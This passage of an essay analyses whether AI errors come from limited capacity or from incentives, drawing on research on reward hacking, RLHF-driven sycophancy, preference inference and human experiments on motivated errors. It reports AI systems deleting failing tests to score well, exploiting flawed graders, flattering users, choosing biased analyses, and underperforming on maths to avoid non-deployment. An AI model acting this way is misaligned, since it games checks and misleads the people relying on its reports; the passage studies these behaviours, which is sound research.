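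A penalty can remove the failure if it exceeds what each exploit gains over honest work. The agent then never chooses an exploit, however many actions it examines. But the penalty has to cover every exploit. If the developer's checks detect only nine in ten, 0.1% of actions still score higher than honest work, and the last column applies. An agent that searches ten times as widely then finds one of these actions almost as often as the original agent found an exploit without the penalty.

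A common version of this search is best-of-n, where a system writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n, that finding a rare exploit depends on how rare it is and how many answers the system draws. He also shows why a flawed proxy can be harmless. If it overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so more search finds better answers. The example above goes badly because it assumes that worthless actions score highest. Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which, depending on the proxy, more search can steadily raise true quality, steadily lower it, raise it and then lower it, or lower it and then raise it.

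He also gives a case in which the ranking did go wrong. An automatic process was revising the instructions for a system that identified defects, and an AI judge scored the explanations. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Training on reward can have a similar effect to search, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove for training on human feedback (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They consider users who reveal a false belief, and compare answers that agree with it to answers that correct it. In an idealised version of the training, their result becomes very simple if all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another:

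odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β·a)

Here a is the extra reward for agreeing, β (beta) is how hard the training pushes towards reward, and e is about 2.72. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time before training, and agreeing earns one extra point. After training, it agrees 54% of the time with β = 1 and 90% of the time with β = 3.

Under the formula, capability can also help. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when a model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user thinks. If the model initially agrees only 0.1% of the time, β = 3 raises this to just 2%. But β = 10 would raise it to 96%, so knowledge protects the model only up to a point. Developers who trained a more knowledgeable model harder on the same reward could lose everything they had gained from its knowledge.

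The remedy again is to change the reward. Deducting one point for agreeing with a false belief leaves the model's rate of agreement at 30%, however strong the training is, and a larger deduction lowers that rate. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. To apply it, developers need to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is easy in arithmetic and much harder in politics.

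More data of the same kind would not remove the extra reward for agreement if the people who compare answers tend to prefer the agreeable one. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix this, because a choice between two answers can't show whether the rater found one better or merely more pleasant. That seems right if the raters and the question stay the same, but the argument doesn't rule out asking them something else, such as whether the answer contains an error.

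### Whether capability repairs the objective

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a general reason to expect exploitation to get worse as models become smarter. A score reduces a complicated goal to a number, so very different pieces of work can earn the same score. For example, a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal marks. Training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce, which is often the fabrication.

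But whether honest work or cheating is easier depends on the model. A model that can barely write proofs has a strong reason to fake them, though it may lose that reason as it gets better at writing them. If a score has a maximum, such as passing every test, an agent that can reach it honestly gains nothing by cheating. In the search example, the share of actions that score higher than honest work should shrink as honest work improves. This improvement helps much less when the score has no obvious maximum, as with approval, because adding some flattery to a correct answer might still earn a little more.

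More capable agents should also misunderstand people less. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to make the failing tests pass, and the assistant deletes them. A weak assistant may have taken the request literally, but a stronger one would know that the developer wanted working code. The stronger assistant may still not do what the developer meant, because an agent can understand an aim without adopting it. If deleting the tests earned the highest score throughout training, the assistant learned to delete them, and its understanding may only help it predict which deletions the developer will notice.

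*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports this distinction by measuring how well models represent what a flawed evaluator will accept, separately from whether they exploit it. In all three model families compared, the version trained to follow instructions scored higher on this measure than the version without that training. In Llama 3, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.82. However, safety behaviour could partly suppress the exploitation. In one test environment, exploitation appeared only above a certain model size, and only once the models showed this knowledge of the evaluator. Better understanding may therefore be necessary for some failures, but it doesn't always lead to them.

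A highly capable system could also adopt the right aim. Herd argues that an intelligent system could, logically, want above all to follow instructions. The objection to relying on capability is only that somebody has to give the system that aim, and making it more capable doesn't do that.

A further reply is that accurate beliefs help with almost any aim. An agent trying to win at chess, cure a disease or maximise its score does better if it knows the facts, so both capability and reward should push it towards the truth. This is a good reason to expect less self-deception in machines than in people, particularly as machines have no obvious need to keep up their morale. But an agent can hold accurate beliefs and still report dishonestly, as the good-news assistant did after counting correctly. If anything, an agent trying to deceive a grader needs accurate beliefs more than most, because it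 has to know what the grader will check.

### Sycophancy as borrowed motivation

Herd studied human thought with neural network models of the brain for about 23 years before moving to AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend). He regards sycophancy as the language-model equivalent of motivated reasoning, in which people lean towards what they want to believe. He expects language models to have less motivated reasoning of the human kind because they lack the pride, competitiveness and shame that produce it, although they may pick up traces from human text. He attributes sycophancy to the motives of the people whose ratings trained the model, which leans towards what they wanted to hear.

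The comparison fits the formulas above fairly well. In both cases an answer brings a reward that doesn't depend on its accuracy, and the error grows with the size of that reward. But a person who acts on a pleasant falsehood eventually suffers for it, which limits how far the belief can get from the truth. When a model flatters a user, the user suffers instead, and the model's score falls only if a rater notices.

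Herd thinks that sycophancy will make models inaccurate but not misaligned, and that misalignment is the more important problem. This is plausible if "misaligned" means having goals that conflict with people's. But a model that knows the right answer and withholds it to please someone is misaligned in the Codex paper's sense, as long as it could tell that the user wanted the truth. So Herd's view depends partly on whether sycophancy changes what the model believes or only what it tells people. He still worries that the inaccuracy could ruin AI agents as a source of sane advice.

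Herd suggests making the system look for evidence against its favoured answer whenever a question is important enough to justify the extra computation. People can do this too but often don't want to, whereas a developer can build the check in. One commenter objected that if developers then trained the whole system on reward, and the bias raised the score, training would tend to weaken the check. Herd replied that he wasn't sure developers would train the whole system this way. He also expected the check to run only when a correct answer mattered to the task, so it would reduce performance very little.

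## Whether behaviour can show which kind an error is

Testing the prediction about AI means sorting errors by cause, often from behaviour alone. The miscounting assistant and the good-news assistant both report seven passing tests when five passed. More reports could help tell them apart if the miscounting assistant sometimes counted too few, but an assistant that counts every duplicated line twice would only err upwards.

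*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from what the agent does.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as p(R) = π.

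- R is the reward, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1.
- p is the planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. It contains all the agent's skill, biases and limits.
- π is the policy, or what the agent does in every situation.

The observer has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

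Suppose the assistant can report either five or seven, and it reports seven. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Score for "five" | Score for "seven" | How it chooses | Mistake by its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent agent that wants good news | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest score | None |
| Agent with the opposite goal that does the worst it can | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest score | As large as possible |
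| Agent that follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Reports seven whatever the scores | None |

The fixed rule ignores the scores, so any goal could replace its zeros, even a wish for accurate reports, and the agent would still report seven. This is enough to prove that every goal is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. More observation can't help, because the observer already knows everything the agent would do.

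The explanations also disagree about whether seven is a mistake. This matters because a capacity-limited error is a mistake by the agent's own aim, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal that aim. Acting on a guess about it could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that for any course of action, the agent's behaviour is compatible with some goal by which that action falls at least half as far short of the best result as the worst possible choice could.

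### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, odd explanations such as an agent that perversely gets everything wrong are among the simplest, even though they sound needlessly complicated.

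Running an explanation's planner on its reward produces the policy and takes only one short extra instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each explanation in the table is at most slightly longer than that program. For the competent agent, for example, the only addition needed is "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else".

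A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to include, for example, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues for this part of the result but doesn't prove it. Since real goals and real limits produce a person's behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain them, and then the odd explanations would be no shorter than the realistic one. In the paper's 2018 reviews, a referee called a version of the assumption strong and unjustified but found the reply to this objection convincing.

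Even without that assumption, reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Simplicity therefore gives very little reason to think that someone wants what they usually get, rather than wanting the opposite and nearly always failing to get it.

### The assumption that has to come from outside

We dismiss the reversed explanation because we assume that people are fairly competent at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they specify what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely, and observation alone can't supply them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

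People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

An assumption that is nearly right may still lead an observer to the wrong conclusion. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines an observer who is slightly wrong about how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. However small the mistake, the reward the observer infers can be almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case, and typical mistakes may cause much smaller errors.

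An experimenter can find out what caused one error without a full account of the agent's goals, by changing the possible causes one at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann's own poker example shows how this could work. Alice calls with a hand that loses only to four tens, although Bob is playing very confidently. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his confidence means he has the tens. When the experimenter shows her that Bob's hand is weaker, she will call if she wants money and fold if she wants him to win.

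The theorem covers experiments too, because the policy includes what Alice would do in each of them. The experiment is informative only if we assume that she uses new information to get what she wants. Experiments on errors need similar assumptions: that agents respond to rewards, that they use extra time to pursue their aims, and that the experimenter has changed only one cause.

### Four probes

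The table shows what four such changes should do to the report of seven.

| Change | Miscounting assistant | Good-news assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more time | Moves towards five | Stays at seven |
| Raise the reward for accuracy | Moves towards five if more effort helps | Moves to five once accuracy pays better than good news |
| Remove the benefit of good news | Stays at seven | Moves to five |
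| Make bad news the profitable report | Stays at seven | Drops below five |

Giving an agent **more time** to see whether an error goes away can mislead in both directions. A capacity error such as a miscount will survive if the assistant wasn't short of time, or if it rereads the log with the same faulty method. A motivated error may disappear, for example if the manager who stopped reading at a pleasant number has to finish the log. A motivated error may also get worse, because an agent can use the time to look for support for the answer it prefers.

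*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) shows that more analysis can lead an AI agent away from the right answer. Yang gave four agents synthetic medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. He called the exposure either alcohol, which the agents had already rated the more likely cause, or COVID-19 vaccination, and kept the numbers the same. A sound analysis showed real harm, but a flawed one that adjusted for events after the exposure could hide it. After first running the sound analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of about one more command when the exposure was alcohol and 4.5 when it was the vaccine. It settled on the flawed analysis in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccine runs. The agent chose to do this extra work, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an experimenter allowed it more time.

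**A higher reward for accuracy** should reduce both kinds of error, so a fall in errors is weak evidence about their cause. The reward justifies more steps of thought in the anchoring example, and it increases the loss from holding a distorted belief. This test is more useful if the experimenter also holds thinking time fixed. If the report then improves, the assistant probably had the right count already, although it may just have concentrated harder.

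Paying for accuracy can also distort what people report. A manager who will lose a bonus if the software is late might insure against that loss by betting that the tests failed. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) warns that such stakes may confound findings about motivated beliefs, and offers a way to correct for them. A poor score doesn't prove a lack of ability either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a model that did worse at mathematics when told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment.

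**Removing the benefit of good news** is close to what the MASK benchmark does. The change must not affect what the model believes about the facts, so Ren and colleagues avoid pressure that cites new evidence, which a model might reasonably believe. The experimenter also has to remove the manager's bonus before the manager opens the log, because once the manager believes the count is seven, removing the bonus won't correct that belief.

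The two kinds of error are harder to tell apart in AI, because removing a reward doesn't remove what a model learned from it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes during training. The agent may learn to report what is correct or to report what the engineer would say, and the two differ only on bugs the engineer would miss. The paper proves that training can't guarantee an honest agent if it depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour any of several equally capable agents. By the same reasoning, an assistant rewarded for good news in training may have learned to pursue good news for its own sake. Telling it that nobody will score a report would then not change what it writes, so an error that came from incentives would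 look like one that came from limited capacity, such as a miscount.

The most informative change is to reward reports of failure instead of success, because a simple miscount shouldn't change direction with the reward. The change of direction matters because an error can favour one result without any motive. If the log begins with "expected passes: 8", anchoring may pull the count upwards even though nobody gains from it. An anchored count should stay high when the reward is reversed, provided that the line stays in place and the new instructions don't introduce another number, as a bonus for finding "at least eight failures" would.

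Changing people's stakes is a better test of whether incentives cause an error than comparing people whose stakes already differ. Managers who benefit from good news, for example, may also have had honest reasons to expect it. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* argues formally that for anyone with a motive to believe something, there could be an unmotivated person with different starting beliefs who reaches the same conclusions from any evidence. The experimenter should therefore assign the stakes at random. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* argues that research on political beliefs has yet to manipulate motives cleanly. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) offers another solution, which is to use messages that an unmotivated person would find equally credible whether or not they were welcome.

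Yang reversed the data instead of the benefit, using a second set of records in which the exposure did no harm but the flawed analysis could make it look harmful. With the original records, the agent GLM-5.2 chose the flawed analysis more often for the vaccine (72% of runs) than for alcohol (40%). With the reversed records, it did so in 20% of alcohol runs and never for the vaccine. A fixed opinion about how to analyse vaccine data would not explain the switch. But GLM-5.2 was favouring conclusions that matched its prior views, and the experiment doesn't show that it gained by doing so. The switch is good evidence of biased analysis and much weaker evidence of an incentive. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the flawed analysis, so the bias isn't inevitable.

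Some errors will change with both the time available and the incentives. The manager may stop at seven because the log is long and because seven is a welcome result. Either a shorter log or having no stake in the result would then have prevented the mistake. Reporting how much the error changes with each probe is more informative than calling it capacity-limited or incentive-driven, since either label would leave out one of the causes.

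### Sorting errors by what happened to them

Suppose an assistant wrongly reports a count of seven, and a newer version gets the count right. The old error could have been a miscount, which greater capability should remove, or the assistant could have reported seven because it was good news. If the error is classed as a miscount because it disappeared, and would have been blamed on incentives had it persisted, then the prediction that AI will outgrow capacity errors can't fail. It also can't be used to identify which of today's errors will fade.

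Models' repetition of popular misconceptions rose with model size and then fell, which shows how easily this could happen. Someone who sorted errors by outcome would have blamed incentives during the rise and limited capacity after the fall, and would have counted both trends as confirming the prediction.

Resource-rational analysis can have the same problem when theorists choose the limits to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that theorists could in principle use it to redefine many biases as the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. They add that this seems extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

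Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying errors before checking whether they persist. They can apply the probes to an older model, record which errors respond to time and which to benefits, and then test a more capable model on the same tasks. They also need independent evidence that the reward stayed the same. Otherwise, if an incentive-driven error disappeared, a defender of the prediction could claim that the reward had changed.

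Even then, the probe that uses extra thinking time to identify capacity-limited errors also increases computation per answer, which is one of the three stand-ins for capability. If a researcher selects errors because they shrink with more thinking, the same result can't also confirm the prediction. Those errors can test it only across model sizes or generations. To test the prediction with thinking time, the researcher has to sort the errors some other way, such as by reversing the benefit. But an error that stays the same when the benefit is reversed could also come from missing knowledge or a copied habit, so the researcher needs separate evidence that a limit caused it.

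## Experiments on people that vary pay and motive

Economists have tested the distinction between limits and motives in experiments on people by changing one at a time, and the results have given little support to two predictions. The first is that a large enough payment for the right answer will eliminate an error that people make only because careful thinking is a chore. The second is that giving people a selfish reason to make an error will change nothing if the error comes purely from limited capacity.

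### A month's income for the right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of pay, with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. For a correct answer, students earned either nothing, 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30, a normal laboratory payment) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The top bonus was more than the students' median monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

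Each student was tested on two of four biases, the first without pay and without knowing that the second would be paid. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to standard or high pay, so those two pay levels can be compared fairly. The unpaid round always came first, so practice or tiredness could distort comparisons with it.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is to begin with. In one problem, people estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has it, given that 1% of women screened at age 40 have the disease, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 without it, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. People usually answer far too high, and some just give the test's 80% detection rate.

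The card problem, known as the Wason selection task, tests whether people think through possibilities they can't see. A friend says that in his deck, every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The cards on the table show 3, 8, green and brown. The task is to turn over only the cards that could prove him wrong, which are the 8 and the brown card. Many people choose the green card, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

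Two puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people think of 10 first.

In the anchoring task, students saw a number near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They then said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate.

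The base-rate and card problems also came in a more intuitive form. The base-rate problem, about cancer, used counts of women and a diagram instead of percentages. The card problem was set in a bar where nobody under 18 may drink alcohol, and the student had to decide whom to check.

| Task | Seconds per question, standard → high pay | Correct, no pay | Correct, standard pay | Correct, high pay |
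|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting-answer puzzles | 157 → 213 | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 → 445 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 → 560 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 → 227 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, intuitive | 106 → 135 | 53% | 59% | 62% |
| Anchoring | 98 → 121 | (see below) | (see below) | (see below) |

High pay made students think for 39% longer on average than standard pay did, but the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only on the tempting-answer puzzles, where about half the answers were still wrong. Anchoring has no accuracy entry because the researchers measured how far the irrelevant number moved the estimates. When that number was 60 higher, estimates were about 29 higher under standard pay and about 30 higher under high pay, so raising the bonus a hundredfold did not weaken the anchor.

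Enke and colleagues' sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the abstract problems. On the intuitive base-rate problem, it could not rule out a gain as large as 18 points, so pay may have helped there about as much as it did on the puzzles.

The 68 people who forecast these results, some of them researchers and the rest Harvard students who had studied experimental economics, expected accuracy to rise by about a quarter from no pay to standard pay, and by another quarter from standard to high pay. They correctly predicted that the biases would persist, but when their forecasts were wrong, they were usually too optimistic.

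### Why the money bought so little

The students probably paid attention to the bonus and believed they would get it. About two-thirds of them later recalled the exact amount, and they worked noticeably longer for it. Large sums also change behaviour in other experiments. In the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, higher stakes move people towards the self-interested choices that standard economics predicts. But people in that game already know how to accept an offer they would otherwise have refused, while a student who wants to solve the cancer problem may still not know how.

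Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. Among students on the same pay, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. This correlation may understate the benefit of time, because students who found a question hard may have spent longer on it. But the pattern across tasks also supports the suggestion. Students can disprove the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding up the prices, since if the ball costs 10, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120, whereas the cancer problem offers no such simple way to detect a wrong answer.

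The intuitive versions also support this. At standard pay, setting the card problem in a bar raised the share of correct answers from 19% to 59%, although the logic was the same. No amount of pay had nearly as large an effect. The new wording let students use reasoning they already had, without giving them more memory or time.

The anchoring result counts against the resource-rational explanation that people anchor because they stop adjusting early. In the earlier example of adjusting from 60 towards 100, making accuracy a hundred times more valuable is like cutting the penalty for each step from 1 to 0.01. The person should then take 30 steps instead of 10, and the error should fall from 4.3 to about 0.05. The students spent only 24% longer and were just as anchored. Enke and colleagues conclude that their study directly tests the resource-rational account and contradicts it.

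A defender could reply that each extra step removes only a tiny share of the error for someone who has little idea how far away Jupiter is, so stopping early is sensible even with a month's income at stake. This could be true, but then these students would be stopping because more thinking is ineffective rather than because it takes too much effort, and a theorist would need separate evidence of that.

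Paying people more also doesn't increase their capacity. It can persuade them to use more of the memory and attention they have, but a student offered a bonus of 13,000 shillings has no more of either than one offered 130. So the experiment is strong evidence against blaming these biases on laziness, but weak evidence about what a more capable mind would do. Time wasn't the limit either, because students had up to 100 minutes and none of them used it all. To test capacity, an experimenter would have to change something other than pay, for instance by giving people a method, a calculator or notes to reduce the load on their memory.

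The students also decided for themselves how much longer to think. High pay added 72 seconds per question on average, and the effect of an extra hour is unknown. Nerves could also have cancelled some of the benefit, since very large rewards make some people perform worse. The students' confidence in their answers hardly differed between pay levels. They may have suspected that more effort wouldn't help, or felt sure of their wrong answers from the start.

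### Adding a zero

A motive can produce errors on problems that almost everyone can solve. In *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024), people chose between money for themselves and money for charity in situations where they could blame a selfish choice on confusion. The paper's 2022 version reports three sets of experiments, with 5,432 subjects, on simple addition, correlation neglect (counting repeated information as if it were independent evidence) and anchoring.

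The addition experiment needs no statistics to understand. According to the 2019 version, participants chose between a payment to themselves and a donation, and the donation might be either of these:

- 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents
- 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 + 0 cents

Both come to 220 cents, so anyone who would give up a certain sum for the first should give up the same sum for the second. But adding the zero cut the share of participants who chose the donation by about 6 percentage points.

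Exley and Kessler tested whether the zero affected choices because longer sums are harder or because a zero makes a list look worse. They had people choose between two payments that both went to charity, so that they had nothing to gain personally, and the zero no longer affected their choices. When participants only had to work out the totals, they got 98% of them right, with or without the zero.

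So people could add up the donation, and did so when they had nothing to gain from a mistake. Exley and Kessler think acting confused helps people excuse a selfish choice. Keeping the money looks less mean if the donation seemed unimpressive than if the person knew charity would get 220 cents. The participants probably did not believe the donation was smaller, and in that respect they resemble the good-news assistant more than the self-deceived manager.

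The control condition may have removed more than the selfish motive. People can choose between two donations by comparing two totals, but weighing their own money against a charity's has no arithmetical answer. Wording might matter more in the second kind of choice, even for people who aren't looking for an excuse. A 6-point change also means that about six people in a hundred chose differently, and the experiment can't identify them.

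Another experiment in the 2019 version found both causes at work. Some participants read that charities A, B, C and D would each receive 55 cents. Others also read that charity E would receive nothing. Both groups knew that unlisted charities would get nothing. Mentioning charity E made people less willing to give up their own money. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when only charities stood to gain. Some people seem to have reacted to the mention of charity E without a selfish motive, and a selfish motive made the reaction much stronger.

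Simpler problems, closer attention and more experience should reduce errors from limited capacity, but they did little to reduce the motivated errors. That makes sense if participants already knew the right answer. It also counts against Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can build a respectable case for it, or at least suggests that an excuse as weak as being unable to add zero is enough.

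In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reran the published analysis with the original data and code and reproduced every result exactly. Missing data on individual participants limited their tests of how robust the results were. Their check rules out mistakes in the calculations but doesn't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

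### When a motive reduces a bias

Exley and Kessler found that selfish motives could either worsen or reduce correlation neglect and anchoring. A researcher therefore cannot isolate the motivated part of a bias by measuring the bias with no motive present and counting only what exceeds that level.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two independent experts estimate what a donation will be worth, one at 100 cents and the other at 300. If they are equally reliable, a sensible estimate is 200. But suppose you hear the first expert's figure from three different people and the second expert's figure only once. Averaging all four reports as though they were independent gives 150, or 250 if the second expert's figure is the one repeated.

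Someone who wants to keep their money benefits from a low estimate of the donation's value. In the first case, counting the repeats makes the donation look worse, so they have a reason to make the mistake. In the second, it makes the donation look better, so they have a reason to notice that three of the reports are the same. They are equally able to spot the repetition both times, but they do so only when it helps them justify keeping the money. Anchoring can work the same way, since someone who wants to undervalue the donation benefits from a low anchor and has a reason to ignore a high one.

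This makes the earlier alternative explanation less convincing. If choices about one's own money were simply more sensitive to wording, we would expect more errors of every kind. It's hard to see why people would handle repeated information better exactly when doing so justified keeping the money.

The anchoring choices in the 2019 version are stranger. Participants were less willing to choose a donation of 200 cents when the screen described it as "400 − 200" or as the smaller of 400 and 200. With ordinary anchoring, mentioning 400 should have made the donation look larger. The opposite happened, and only when participants had a selfish motive. Perhaps 200 looked small beside 400, or perhaps any complication would have served as an excuse. Either way, it's misleading to call this the same error the Nairobi students made, even though both are labeled "anchoring".

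### Flattering news that arrives twice

Most people want to think well of their own intelligence, so researchers can use this desire to test motives without involving charity. Correlation neglect is a useful bias to combine with this motive because it also occurs when nobody has a reason to prefer one answer. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double-count information that reaches them through several channels, as when different news outlets repeat one story. People made fewer mistakes when the researchers drew attention to the repetition or simplified it, as we would expect if the cause is limited capacity.

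Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, tested whether people are more likely to miss that news is repeated when it flatters them. Participants took a short IQ test and estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half. A computer then produced two independent reports, one blue and one green, each with a two-thirds chance of naming the correct half. One computer player, Ann, showed them the blue report. Another, Bob, showed them either the blue report again or the green one, with equal probability, and didn't reveal which.

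Suppose Ann and Bob agree. If Bob is repeating the blue report, they are certain to agree. If he is showing the green one, they agree only when both reports are right or both are wrong, and the chance of that is

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

Agreement is therefore a sign of repetition. For someone who thought they had an even chance of being in the top half, the probability that Bob's report is new falls from 50% to

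(5/9) ÷ (1 + 5/9) = 5/14, or about 36%

The exact figure depends on how confident the person was beforehand, but it always lies between 25% and 40%.

Participants' answers were generally too high. Among those who scored in the bottom half, the average answer was 46% when both reports said "bottom" and 49% when both said "top". Bolte and Fan estimate that good news raised the answer by 4 percentage points (p = 0.036) across all 444 people who saw two matching reports about themselves, after adjusting for their test performance and the correct answer.

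The researchers then replaced the test result with a ball drawn from a set of 20, marked "top" or "bottom" in proportions that matched each person's earlier confidence. The probabilities were almost the same, but nobody's ego was involved. Good news no longer made people more likely to treat the reports as independent, and if anything the difference went slightly the other way. People still underestimated the repetition. Most of the error occurred without the motive, which added a little more when the news was good.

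The extra error also looked like a failure to think. Two flattering reports led about 10% of participants to answer exactly 50%, the chance before they had seen anything, instead of a figure below 50%. Someone who didn't understand the problem or didn't bother with it might well give the same answer. Only comparing responses to good and bad news shows that some of these participants had a motive.

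This result is weaker than the others. The effect is small and only moderately significant, and it didn't appear when participants had to guess outright whether Bob's report was new. Flattering reports also didn't change people's beliefs about their own scores significantly more than unflattering ones did. Bolte and Fan say an effect of this size would be too small to detect in those beliefs, and might be larger with more than two reports. That is possible, but they haven't tested it.

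In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2022) varied how relevant a task seemed to participants' egos and found further evidence that self-image affects beliefs. Participants updated their beliefs about their own performance optimistically because they valued thinking well of themselves. Those who received more bad news also played down how much the task mattered. Since people protect their self-image in more than one way, an experimenter who looks for only one kind of error may miss the others.

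### Bad news that fades

Forgetting can depend on what people would rather remember, and not only on limited capacity. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Florian Zimmermann gave people feedback on how their performance in an IQ test compared with other people's. Good feedback had a lasting effect on what they believed about themselves, while bad feedback lowered their opinion of themselves at first, but much of that effect had gone a month later. They also remembered bad feedback less well than good feedback.

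If memory were only too small, people would forget good and bad news at about the same rate. Bad news might also fade faster for reasons unrelated to motive, such as being more surprising and fitting less well with what people knew about themselves. But Zimmermann also found that paying for accuracy weakened the tendency to forget bad news faster, which agrees with Bénabou and Tirole's claim that motivated beliefs respond to incentives. Money offered at the time of recall can't restore a memory that no longer exists, so if it helps, the person must still have had some access to the bad news, or at least have been able to work out that there had been some.

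Across this experiment and the one in Nairobi, pay weakened an error that had a motive behind it but left anchoring, which had none, as strong as before. This is the opposite of what people often assume, which is that an error comes from too little effort if paying for the right answer removes it, and from a motive if it survives. Someone who is avoiding an unwelcome answer may be able to find it when paid to, but more pay doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to solve the problem.

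The comparison is loose because the tasks, payments and people were all different. Pay improved results on the tempting-answer puzzles, which shows that it can fix errors with no obvious motive when a little more checking is enough. A better experiment would vary both pay and motive on one task. For example, it could offer a small or a very large bonus for spotting repeated reports, and make those reports flattering, unflattering or irrelevant to the participant.

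### One bias with two causes

A name such as "anchoring" or "correlation neglect" describes the form of an error, not its cause. People neglect correlation even when they have no stake in the answer, and having a stake increases or decreases that neglect. The same person might double-count a news story because it is hard to trace where each report came from, and double-count two compliments because they are nice to hear. It therefore makes little sense to classify correlation neglect in general as an error that more capacity will or won't cure. Researchers have to establish the cause for a particular task with particular rewards.

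Motives and limits can also combine to cause errors. Exley and Kessler argue that people appeal to the possibility of an honest mistake to justify what they do, and this works best on problems where honest mistakes are common. Greater ability might then remove some motivated errors along with the limits, because an expert who misjudges an easy problem can't plausibly claim to have been confused. The addition experiment suggests that this protection is weak, since some people used having to add a zero as an excuse even though nearly everyone can do it.

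## Studies of whether more intelligent people err less

If limited capacity causes an error, people with more capacity should make it less often. Psychologists can't enlarge someone's working memory for an experiment, so they compare people who already differ in intelligence. They usually report the result as a correlation, r, between intelligence scores and success at avoiding the error. An r of 0 means the scores don't help predict who makes the error, and an r of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

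Comparing more and less intelligent people is a weak substitute for observing how errors change as capability grows. Human brains all share the same design, so the range among people is tiny compared with the range of sizes among language models. More intelligent people also tend to have more schooling, and may avoid an error because they were taught the rule.

Most participants are university students, which narrows the range further. If r is 0.5 in the whole population, but students' scores are only 60% as spread out as everyone's, r among students would be about 0.33. A weak correlation in a student sample could therefore mean that the correlation in the population is moderate, although a narrow range can't by itself reduce a real correlation to zero.

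### Classic errors that intelligence does not reduce

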